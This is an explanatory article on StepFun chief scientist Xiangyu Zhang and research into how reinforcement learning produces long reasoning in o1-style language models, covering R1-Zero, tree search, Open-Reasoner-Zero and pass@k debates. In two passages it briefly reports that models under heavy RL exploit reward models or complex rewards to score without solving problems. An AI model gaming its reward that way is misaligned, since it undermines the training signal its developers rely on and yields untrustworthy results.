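# Xiangyu Zhang on why o1-style reasoning works and how reinforcement learning scales

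## Who Xiangyu Zhang is and what o1 changed

Xiangyu Zhang (张祥雨) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief scientist of StepFun, a Shanghai company that builds large language models. He is best known for ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition paper he wrote with three others. Its design for very deep networks later spread to most kinds of neural network, including language models. More recently he has worked on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first of these to become widely known. Researchers have since argued about why such models work and how much further their training can go.

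### From ResNet to StepFun

The computer science bibliography dblp has a dozen numbered entries for people called Xiangyu Zhang. The ResNet author is *Xiangyu Zhang 0005*, not the Purdue University researcher listed as 0001. Entry 0005 lists a 2017 doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University, a period at Microsoft Research Asia and a post at the Beijing company Megvii. It also includes several code generation papers among the vision papers. These are probably a namesake's, since they have a quite different circle of co-authors (Yu Zhou, Guang Yang, Taolue Chen).

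Zhang developed ResNet with Kaiming He, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun. Researchers had noticed that adding layers to a deep network could make it worse, even on the images it had trained on. ResNet gives each block of layers a bypass, so a block that receives an input x passes on x + F(x), where F(x) is what the block computes. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can drive F towards zero and x goes through unchanged. Zhang and his co-authors trained networks of up to 152 layers this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one of 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has the same kind of bypass around its layers. In his remarks of December 2026, Zhang discussed depth again, this time as a question about reasoning.

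After Microsoft, Zhang worked at Megvii, a company known for face recognition, and then at StepFun, which the former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin founded in April 2023. *阶跃星辰* (2026), a history of StepFun in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, describes Zhang as the key figure on the algorithm side and traces most of the core algorithm team to Megvii. His reputation helped with hiring. One engineer who joined in December 2023 told Huxiu that what they remembered from a friend's recommendation was that the company had its own graphics processors and that Zhang was there.

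By January 2026 Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* listed Zhang as chief scientist in StepFun's four-person management team, with Jiang as chief executive, Zhu Yibo as chief technology officer and Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, as the new chairman. Jiang and Yin also speak publicly for the company. According to Huxiu, Jiang set the roadmap that StepFun has followed since its founding, from single-medium models through multimodal ones to a "world model". It should not be read as Zhang's account of reasoning.

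### From a prompt to a reward

A language model begins with pretraining. Its developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ they minimise

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", it may produce the answer or "What is 18 × 25?", because the next line of a school worksheet is often another question.

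Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own attempts. Suppose the training program draws eight attempts at 17 × 24, and a short piece of code compares the final number in each with the known answer, 408. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This is a verifiable reward: a fixed check computes it, and no person or second model has to judge the work. Say three of the eight attempts end in 408:

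- One splits the sum correctly: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408.
- Another goes wrong and recovers. It takes 17 × 4 to be 58, arrives at 398, then goes back over the multiplication, finds 68 and ends at 408.
- The third is luck: 17 × 20 = 330, 17 × 4 = 78, total 408.

In one common recipe the program subtracts the group's average reward, here 3/8 or 0.375, from each attempt's own reward. The three successes get +0.625 and the five failures get −0.375. It then changes the weights in the direction

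$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$ on prompt $x$. In words, every token of a successful attempt becomes somewhat more likely next time, and every token of a failed one somewhat less.

The check covers only the final number, so RL reinforces the lucky attempt as much as the careful one. This matters less over thousands of problems, because two errors seldom cancel and sloppy arithmetic gives a wrong answer more often than a right one. The second attempt also passes because the check ignores its faulty multiplication. When the model goes back to that multiplication, it is engaging in reflection, which means questioning, checking or revising its earlier reasoning. Nobody has to ask for reflection or mark it. If going back makes the right answer more likely, RL makes going back more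 common. A long chain of thought is a text with many such passages, running perhaps to thousands of tokens before the answer.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the weights do not change. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 3/8, pass@1 is 37.5%, pass@4 is about 85% and pass@8 is about 98%. RL could raise pass@1 on this problem to nearly 100% while barely changing pass@8. Researchers disagree about whether that would count as a new ability or a more reliable old one.

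Developers can apply RL directly to a base model, which is called zero RL, or first show the model worked reasoning examples. They can also use richer signals than the final answer, such as those from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It would give "17 × 4 = 58" a low score, whereas checking the final answer shows only that 398 is wrong. In explicit search, an outside procedure keeps several partial calculations, scores them, drops the branch with the 58 in it and extends the best of the rest.

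*MiMo* (Xiaomi LLM-Core Team, 2025) describes a real example of the basic sequence. The team pretrained a small model, MiMo-7B, on 25 trillion tokens, then trained it with RL on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The number of problems understates the amount of RL training, because the model generates its own training text by attempting each problem repeatedly.

### What OpenAI announced

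OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after months of rumour about a project code-named Strawberry. It also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One shows accuracy rising as OpenAI uses more computation for RL. The other shows it rising as the trained model uses more computation to think about each question, known as test-time compute.

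Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, and over the range shown accuracy roughly follows a + b log C, where C is compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The trend cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes, so outsiders could see the shape of the trend but not how much compute each gain took.

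The two charts attracted so much attention because "scaling" had until then mostly meant pretraining, where more parameters, text and computation lowered prediction error. Cao Yu, in *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, a long reconstruction written at Alibaba soon after the launch, treated train-time and test-time compute as two new scaling laws for RL. The test-time curve was stranger to anyone used to chatbots, because it meant that a developer could raise accuracy after training had ended by using more compute on each question. That extra compute can go into a single longer chain of thought, which was the emphasis with o1, or into many separate answers and a vote among them.

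OpenAI also published samples of the model's reasoning, and one of them is a clear example of reflection. The model has to decode a message using one example of the cipher, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" decodes to "Think step by step". It works out that each coded word is twice as long as the plain one and pairs the letters up, so that "oy" should give T. It adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, 15 + 25 = 40, notes that T is 20, and moves on without identifying 20 as half of 40. It tries subtraction, then remainders, then several vaguer ideas. Later it takes the average, gets 20, and tests the rule on the next pair ("fj" is 6 and 10, which average to 8, or H) and then on the rest of the example.

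With the hard part done, the model still miscounts the last coded word as 22 letters and fails several times to pair them up correctly. It finally numbers the letters one by one and finds 20. The decoded message is "There are three R's in strawberry", a joke on the code name. The reasoning is long and repetitive, and the model plainly backtracks within a single line of text, with no visible tree of alternatives, though a published sample can't establish what happened during training.

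Sequoia Capital, on its page for a podcast with OpenAI's Noam Brown, described backtracking and self-correction as abilities that emerged when the model had more time to think. GZERO Media (2024) was more skeptical, asking within days of the launch whether "reasoning" was just a marketing term for more sophisticated pattern-matching. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* noted that some observers called o1 the biggest step since GPT-4, while others found the progress oversold.

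That argument dates from 2024, and training of this kind is now standard for leading language models. DeepSeek-R1 was the turning point for everyone outside OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it with open weights on 20 January 2025, and it showed that other laboratories could reproduce the approach. Lin Junyang, formerly of Alibaba's Qwen model team, makes the same point in TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*, and recalls that in the first half of 2025 the field mostly worked on getting models to think longer and giving them stronger rewards.

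OpenAI had published the curves for o1 but not the training method. Cao inferred that o1 was a product of self-play, in which a model learns from experience it generates against or with itself. Without a published method, there was still much for people who train such models, including Zhang, to explain.

### Zhang's statements and their dates

Few of Zhang's own statements about reasoning are on record with a date. The most reliable source is a conversation with staff and students at Tsinghua University, an account of which StepFun released on 7 December 2026. Zheng Xinwei (2026), in *反思“窄而深”* ("Rethinking 'narrow and deep'"), reported it for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, with a few direct quotations and much paraphrase. Both StepFun and the reporter chose what to include. However, less than a week after StepFun launched its flagship model, Step 5, the company's chief scientist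 was casting doubt on one of the reasons for the model's design. This makes the account more credible, because a publicity department would be unlikely to invent something so awkward for the company.

A longer interview, from around the middle of 2025, is much harder to use. It was probably on the podcast of Zhang Xiaojun, a technology journalist whose conversations run from two to seven hours. Pod Engine lists transcripts for 101 of the show's 161 episodes, available in full to paying customers, but Xiangyu Zhang is not among the few guests it shows. The web page *Xiangyu Zhang* (2025) mentions a recent Mandarin podcast interview with him but doesn't name the host. An AI system wrote that page and guessed most of the supposed topics, so it is some evidence that an interview took place but can't show what Xiangyu Zhang thinks about o1.

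dblp lists several 2025 papers by Zhang that bear on reasoning, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (March), on zero RL, and *StepFun-Prover Preview* (July). He is fifth of six authors on the first and last of seven on the second. Such papers show what a team tried and measured, which is often more useful than an interview. But not every interpretation in them is necessarily his, so a finding from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is best credited to all six authors.

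The distinction matters because the Tsinghua remarks, as Zheng reports them, are about the length of reasoning and the depth of networks. They don't cover how o1 came to reason or how far RL will scale. The papers are the closest thing to a documented position from Zhang on those two subjects, and it is one he shares with his coauthors.

At Tsinghua, Zhang said that token efficiency, meaning how few output tokens a model needs to complete a task at a given quality, was one of the measures he cared about most in designing Step 5. He called shortening the chain of thought without losing reasoning ability a serious challenge. In theory, he said, a narrow and deep network can do more implicit reasoning, which happens inside its layers and never appears as text. But he credited much of Step 5's efficiency to good post-training data, saw no clear causal evidence that the extra depth had helped,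 and did not think depth alone had solved multi-step reasoning.

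## Reinforcement learning or explicit search: two explanations of long reasoning

After o1 appeared, researchers had two main explanations of how a model might learn to reason at length. One was that RL on final answers is enough. The other was explicit search guided by a process reward model, where the search either runs while the language model answers or produces results that the language model learns to imitate. Under either explanation, a laboratory needs a good base model, a stock of checkable problems and a lot of computation. If search is essential, it also needs a reliable judge of individual steps, which is much harder to build.

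### When going back pays

Zhang's exact position on this is unclear. Zheng's report of the Tsinghua conversation includes nothing from him on what reflection does or where its patterns come from, and without a reliable transcript of his 2025 podcast interview, any answer attributed to him would be guesswork. The evidence for the reinforcement learning explanation therefore has to come from others, mostly DeepSeek.

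His closest remark on this at Tsinghua was that, for StepFun's next model, he might consider a looped design, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly, together with "intermediate supervision". Training would add computing depth gradually and supply a signal along the way, whereas ordinary end-to-end training supplies one only at the output. He was talking about a network's layers rather than written reasoning, but the remark suggests that he doesn't think a signal at the very end is always enough.

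RL encourages reflection only where it makes a correct answer more likely, and a little algebra shows when that happens. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. The model then looks it over and starts again with probability d if the answer is wrong and f if it is right. If the new attempt is also right with probability p, overall accuracy becomes

$$p + p(1-p)(d-f).$$

With p = 0.4, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, accuracy rises from 40% to 49.6%. A model that restarts at random (d = f) writes more without becoming more accurate. So reflection improves accuracy only if the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones better than chance. For a given d and f, the gain is largest on problems the model gets right about half the time.

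This can lead RL to lengthen the text even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Another check helps as long as it still catches more errors than it creates. Real reflection is more complicated than the formula because the failed attempt stays in the text when the model starts again. The model can reuse the correct part of that attempt or repeat the same mistake.

### The case for search

The best argument for search is that a reward on the final answer contains very little information about a long solution. If a model gets each step of a 50-step proof right 95% of the time, it will complete the proof without error only about 8% of the time. With a perfect judge and three tries at each step, it will succeed more than 99% of the time. RL on final answers has to find the bad steps indirectly, by comparing many complete attempts.

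AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was also a precedent. It combined learned judgement with tree search, so it was natural to expect the same combination in mathematics. *A Roadmap to o1 from Reinforcement Learning Perspective* (2024), by researchers at Fudan University, attributes o1's advance to search and learning together. It describes a process reward model as more likely than a final-answer reward for mathematics and code.

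OpenAI could have used search to produce the training data, even though the cipher sample it published is a single stream of text. Chess offers a parallel. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) cites a transformer of 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without any search. It learned from positions that a conventional chess engine had already evaluated by searching, so nobody could tell from its play alone how much search had gone into its training.

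### Building a reasoning tree

Qin and his co-authors, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to build the search version in the four weeks after o1's launch. They began with the eight reasoning samples that OpenAI had released. These ran from 510 tokens for a safety question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem, and harder tasks generally had longer texts. The cipher sample alone contains "Wait" 13 times and "Alternatively" 21 times. To the team this resembled a walk through a tree of possible solutions, with a retreat at each dead end, so they set out to construct such trees and turn them into training text. The procedure went as follows:

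1. The problem forms the root of the tree. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write solutions as numbered lines, proposes several first lines, and each starts a branch.
2. The model proposes several next lines for every branch, down to a fixed depth. With three proposals each time and ten levels, the last level alone would need 3^10, or 59,049, lines.
3. A judge prunes the tree. At most K branches survive each level, so the whole tree needs no more than 3 × K × 10 lines, or 60 if K is 2.
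4. A program walks through the finished tree towards a correct answer. At a point on the correct path it may first enter a wrong branch, follow it to the end and come back. The team allowed one such detour at each point, to stop the text filling up with dead ends.
5. The program joins the lines in the order it visited them and adds the judge's explanation of each error. Models trained on these raw drafts did poorly, so GPT-4o rewrote them as smoother prose, keeping the mistakes and the corrections.

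The pruning step caused the most trouble. The team first used Math-Shepherd, an openly available process reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, but it performed poorly on difficult problems. They compared several judges by F1 score, which combines the share of errors a judge catches with the share of its flagged errors that are real, and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest on both test sets, at 0.855 and 0.880, so the team switched to it. Math-Shepherd scored 0.734 on the one set where they tested it.

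This process produced 327 long solutions. For comparison, the team took 327 direct solutions from the same trees, which left out the wrong turns, and trained the same starting model on each set. On 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, the model scored 47.0% after training on the long solutions and 38.6% after training on the direct ones. A second starting model scored 42.8% and 34.8%, respectively. A further round of training on pairs of right and wrong answers added only 0.2 and 1.2 points.

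One of the published solutions illustrates what the model had learned. The problem gives the expansion of (3t² + 5t + a)(4t² + bt − 2) and asks for a + b. The model correctly finds b = 2, then makes an arithmetic slip and gets a = −3.5. This value should fail the next check, but the model treats −10 − 7 as −16 and accepts it. The last term of the polynomial then requires −2a = 6, which contradicts a = −3.5, so the model goes back, sets a to −3 and gives the correct answer, −1. It never finds the original slip, and it recovered because the problem happened to provide a second way to calculate a.

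A gain of eight points from 327 examples is large, and it is decent evidence that models can learn from seeing mistakes and recoveries. It is much weaker evidence that search explains o1. The long solutions contained o1-mini's explanations and GPT-4o's prose, so some of the gain may have come from imitating stronger models. The experiment is also somewhat circular, because the judge that made the trees workable belonged to the o1 family. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that their account of o1's long reasoning was a hypothesis they could not yet verify.

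Their own project soon changed course. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024) explains that the trees had lacked reflection, so the team had used language models to analyse the earlier steps and identify the errors. It presents distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model (o1), as a cheaper and more reliable source of long reasoning. Distillation is useful for anyone who wants a reasoning model quickly, but it can't explain how the first such model learned to reason.

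### R1-Zero

DeepSeek did away with most of this machinery. *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper published with the model in January 2025, describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying zero RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large base model. The prompt asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, but it neither asked the model to reflect nor recommended a way to solve the problem.

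The reward had two parts. One was a verifiable reward for correctness, which for programming problems meant running the code against tests. The other checked that the model had used the required format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because, under heavy RL, the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. A majority vote over 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. In one much-quoted example, an intermediate version stops partway through an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts over.

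ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译][论文] DeepSeek-R1*, notes in the preface to a Chinese translation that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added a small set of supervised examples before RL when it trained the final R1. R1-Zero was trained without these examples, so it is the cleaner test of whether long reasoning can arise without demonstrations written to teach it.

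DeepSeek had also tried the search route. Its researchers reported three problems with process reward models: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, to judge automatically whether a step is correct, and to stop the model being trained from exploiting the reward model. A process reward model could still help rank finished answers, but they did not think this benefit justified the extra computation in large-scale RL.

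Tree search failed for different reasons. A language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways than there are legal moves in a chess position. The researchers limited how far each branch could expand, but the model then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. They also needed a second model to estimate how promising each partial solution was, and found it difficult to train. They did not conclude that either method was impossible.

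R1-Zero learned long, self-correcting reasoning without explicit search or a step judge, which is strong evidence against the claim that search is necessary. It does not show how OpenAI trained o1, since two laboratories could produce similar behaviour with different methods.

### Where the habit starts

DeepSeek's results with a smaller model give reason to doubt that RL created reflection in R1-Zero. A Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the same examination after large-scale RL, and 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead. The smaller model's answers were just as easy to check as R1-Zero's, but its own attempts seem to have contained less useful reasoning for RL to reinforce.

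Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined before any such RL, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point. This isn't very surprising, because pretraining text includes forum threads, worked solutions and arguments in which people notice and correct mistakes, and a model trained to predict that text will sometimes do the same.

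They also found that R1-Zero's responses with explicit reflection were not reliably more accurate than those without it. A model can write "wait" very often and still be about as likely to restart from a right answer as from a wrong one. In that case, d is no larger than f, and the extra text doesn't improve accuracy.

Some of the growth in length may have come from how DeepSeek's RL method divided each response's training signal by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong answers both receive −0.375, one of 100 tokens gets −0.00375 per token and one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.000375, so the method discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also favours short correct answers over long ones, but on hard problems most attempts are wrong. Liu and colleagues removed the division and found that wrong answers became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. A rising length curve on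 its own is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to think more carefully.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model needs before RL in order to improve from it. They gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen's score rose to about 60% and Llama's to about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

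The team then trained Llama on a small set of examples containing these behaviours before RL began, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, but examples padded to a similar length with meaningless text did not. This experiment is the most informative because the researchers changed the starting behaviour themselves and observed the effect on later learning. Countdown suits backtracking unusually well, so the effect may not be as large on other tasks.

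This contradicts the strong version of the emergence claim, that RL creates reflection from nothing. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which pretraining supplies occasional and often useless reflection, and RL on final answers can make it frequent and, at least sometimes, useful.

### Parallel attempts without a step judge

Search has partly returned, in a form very different from the tree search of 2024. *PaCoRe* ("parallel coordinated reasoning", January 2026), a StepFun paper with Xiangyu Zhang among its many authors, describes a system that makes many attempts at a problem in parallel and then combines them.

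The system works in rounds. The model first writes many separate chains of thought for the same problem. The system cuts each chain down to a short message, roughly its conclusion, and puts the messages into a new prompt with the original question. The model then reasons again from this prompt and either produces messages for another round or gives the final answer.

The shortening gets around the limit on how much text a model can read at once. If 32 attempts take 50,000 tokens each, they total 1.6 million tokens, more than most models can read. If each attempt is shortened to a 500-token message, the next round starts with only 16,000 tokens.

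StepFun's team used RL on the final answer to train the model to combine attempts. A majority vote can only pick the most common answer, so it fails whenever most attempts share the same mistake. A trained model can choose a minority answer, combine parts of several attempts, or reject them all and solve the problem again. With about two million tokens of computation per problem, the 8-billion-parameter PaCoRe model scored 94.5% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, against 93.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than half a problem. It is more impressive that such a small model scored so high.

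PaCoRe keeps the breadth of explicit search but drops the process reward model, which had given Qin's team and DeepSeek so much trouble. Nothing outside the model scores partial solutions, and the model learns which attempts to trust from the final-answer reward. But PaCoRe needs a lot of computation, and two million tokens for one problem is far from the token efficiency that Zhang said he wanted from Step 5.

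## What more reinforcement learning adds to a base model

R1-Zero showed that RL on final answers could produce long reasoning, but DeepSeek published neither the training code nor the training problems. A team from StepFun and Tsinghua University soon released a version that outsiders could rerun, described in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This Zhang is Yinmin Zhang, a co-author of Xiangyu Zhang's.

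### A deliberately plain recipe

The team applied zero RL to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gathered about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems from contests, forums and public collections, including some program-generated ones. They left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their answer checker couldn't grade reliably. They also estimated how often a language model could solve each problem, and dropped those it solved too often or never.

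The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded correct formatting, but the StepFun team found this unnecessary. Even the untrained models often put their answers in the requested place, and rewarding correct answers soon made them do so consistently. The team also worried that a more complicated reward would give the model more ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

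At each training step, the model attempted each of 128 problems 64 times, or 8,192 attempts in all. The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps on the full collection, little more than one pass through it. The team then picked out about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64, and trained it on those for another 100 steps. In total, the model made nearly ten million attempts.

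The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two networks together. One writes the answers. The other, called the critic, takes a partial answer and predicts the reward it will eventually earn. PPO uses these predictions to calculate an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected from that point:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

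Here V is the critic's prediction, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much the calculation relies on the critic instead of the actual outcome. Hu and colleagues set γ and λ to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and because the only reward R comes at the end, the advantage is R − V(s_t). If the critic predicts 0.3 partway through an answer that turns out to be right, the tokens at that point get an advantage of 0.7. If it predicts 0.9 a few lines later, the tokens there get 0.1, since success was already likely.

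Both settings matter more in long answers. With γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of a 5,000-token answer would count for less than 1% of its value at the first token, so the model would learn to keep its answers short. With λ = 0.95, the outcome has almost no direct effect on tokens more than a hundred places from the end, so learning at those tokens depends on the critic being right. In the team's tests, the model learned more slowly and less steadily with λ = 0.95 than with λ = 1.

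DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. As in the 17 × 24 example, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, but it then divides by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same value. GRPO doesn't need the second large network that PPO uses as a critic, but PPO can credit early and late tokens differently if its critic is accurate.

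The StepFun team also removed the KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting version. Training was stable without it, and scores were higher. Later work at a larger scale showed that this result doesn't hold in every setup.

### What the extra training bought

Reward and response length rose during training at all four sizes. In the 7B run, both began to climb faster around step 680. The average length of correct answers containing words such as "wait" or "recheck", which the team used as a sign of reflection, also began to climb faster then. The team read outputs from before and after that step and found the later reflection more pronounced, but did not find the cause.

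The word count is weak evidence, because a longer answer is more likely to contain "however". In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-4o to label reasoning behaviours in ten base models before and during zero RL. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, two of the models StepFun's team used, often checked and backtracked before training, and this changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with checking and backtracking rose from almost zero to about half.

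Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B essentially tied with DeepSeek's zero-RL model of the same size, which was built on the same Qwen base. It scored 48.1% to DeepSeek's 47.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difference of a third of one question. It also scored 92.2% to 91.6% on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and 55.5% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

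Hu and colleagues put more weight on having needed only a tenth of the training steps. But the amount of computation in a step varies. A run with 512 attempts per step would need 16 steps to produce as many attempts as Open-Reasoner-Zero made in one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the computation used.

A more useful comparison is with SimpleRL-Zoo, because Zeng and colleagues trained the same Qwen base models on only about 8,000 problems. The MATH500 scores, in per cent, were:

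| Model size | Base model | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 15.8 | 34.4 | 31.0 |
| 1.5B | 29.6 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| 7B | 64.6 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| 32B | 68.6 | 82.4 | 92.2 |

The larger recipe gave no improvement at the two smallest sizes but added almost ten points at 32B. On AIME 2024, the 32B gap was wider, 48.1% against 27.2%. The two teams used different algorithms and sampling settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of more data or more steps. Still, it suggests that extra RL helps mainly when the base model is strong enough.

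### New ability or better odds

The dispute over whether RL adds new abilities depends mostly on pass@k at large k, which counts solutions that a base model can reach but rarely does. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

Suppose a base model has that 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after RL it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%.

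Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models they tested did better than the base models when k was small, but worse when k was large. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to most of the trained models' correct solutions. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. They concluded that current RL methods mostly improve the odds of finding a solution the base model could already produce.

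One objection is that a model can score well on pass@k by luck when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve a given problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read some of the base models' successful attempts at the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning as well as guesses, so luck weakens their result but doesn't fully explain it.

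In SimpleRL-Zoo, by contrast, Mistral-Small-24B after zero RL beat its own base model by 13 to 30 points at every k up to 128, averaged over two contests. Its score on one attempt eventually exceeded the base model's score on eight. Zeng and colleagues took this as strong evidence that RL had improved the model's basic reasoning. Mistral may have had more to gain than Qwen because its base model seldom checks its work. The Mistral base might also catch up at a k of several thousand, but at that point the distinction between "new" and "very unlikely before" would matter little in practice.

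The best reply to Yue and colleagues came from a longer training run. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to a recent version of the model. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many times they sampled it. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests pass@k at large k hardly changed.

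RL gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails, so the model presumably built the new skill from easier cases and related tasks. The result is a counterexample to the claim that RL can only sharpen skills a model already has. But the Nvidia team began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the result is not evidence about zero RL from a plain base model.

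### Wider first, then narrower

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) applied zero RL to a far larger base model, with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. After 3,600 steps the model scored 89% on AIME 2024, while a 104B model trained the same way had reached only about 72% after 5,200 steps. This fits the pattern in the Qwen table, at thirty times the size.

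Tang and colleagues also found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They concluded that the two sides of the dispute describe successive phases, in which RL first discovers solutions that were dormant in the base model and then makes them reliable. They regard the base model's knowledge as a hard upper limit on what RL can achieve. The plateau doesn't prove this, because pass@1024 also flattens when a test has no unsolved problems left.

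Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that StepFun's advice on the KL penalty may not always hold. When they removed the penalty from the 104B model's first stage of training, the reward eventually crashed. The results probably differed mainly because of how the two teams updated their models. StepFun's team made one update per batch of fresh attempts, whereas Tang and colleagues made several, and small numerical differences between their text-generating and training software built up. They did drop the penalty later, after retraining the base model on shortened versions of its best solutions. They also found that doubling the 104B model's length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made its answers nearly twice as long but increased the reward only marginally.

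A program can list every valid solution to a puzzle in Countdown, the number game from the earlier Qwen and Llama experiment, so researchers can use the game to examine more closely what RL takes away. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO, saved the model at intervals, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles. Coverage is the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appeared in those samples.

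| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model first learned to solve a wider range of puzzles, then lost most of that gain. Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were valid. At 256 attempts, the final model does better than the base model but much worse than the step-50 checkpoint. By step 275, the model still could not solve any of the puzzles it had missed at step 50.

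Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had forgotten the lost solutions or had just stopped trying them. They grouped solutions by their opening move, such as "4 ×", and gave the final model that opening. Its success rate within that group rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. In 28 groups that had vanished from its own samples, it succeeded 53% of the time once given the opening, slightly more often than at step 50. So the model could still complete these solutions but had stopped trying their openings on its own.

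Countdown answers are short, so the choice of first move matters unusually much, but the same narrowing showed up in ordinary mathematics. Zhou and Li tested the 7B Qwen model from SimpleRL-Zoo on six benchmarks. RL had raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0%, but pass@64 only from 75.4% to 76.0%, so the Mistral gain didn't recur with Qwen, even though the recipe came from the same team. In one word problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the final total. After RL, none of 64 did, and most set up the same equation.

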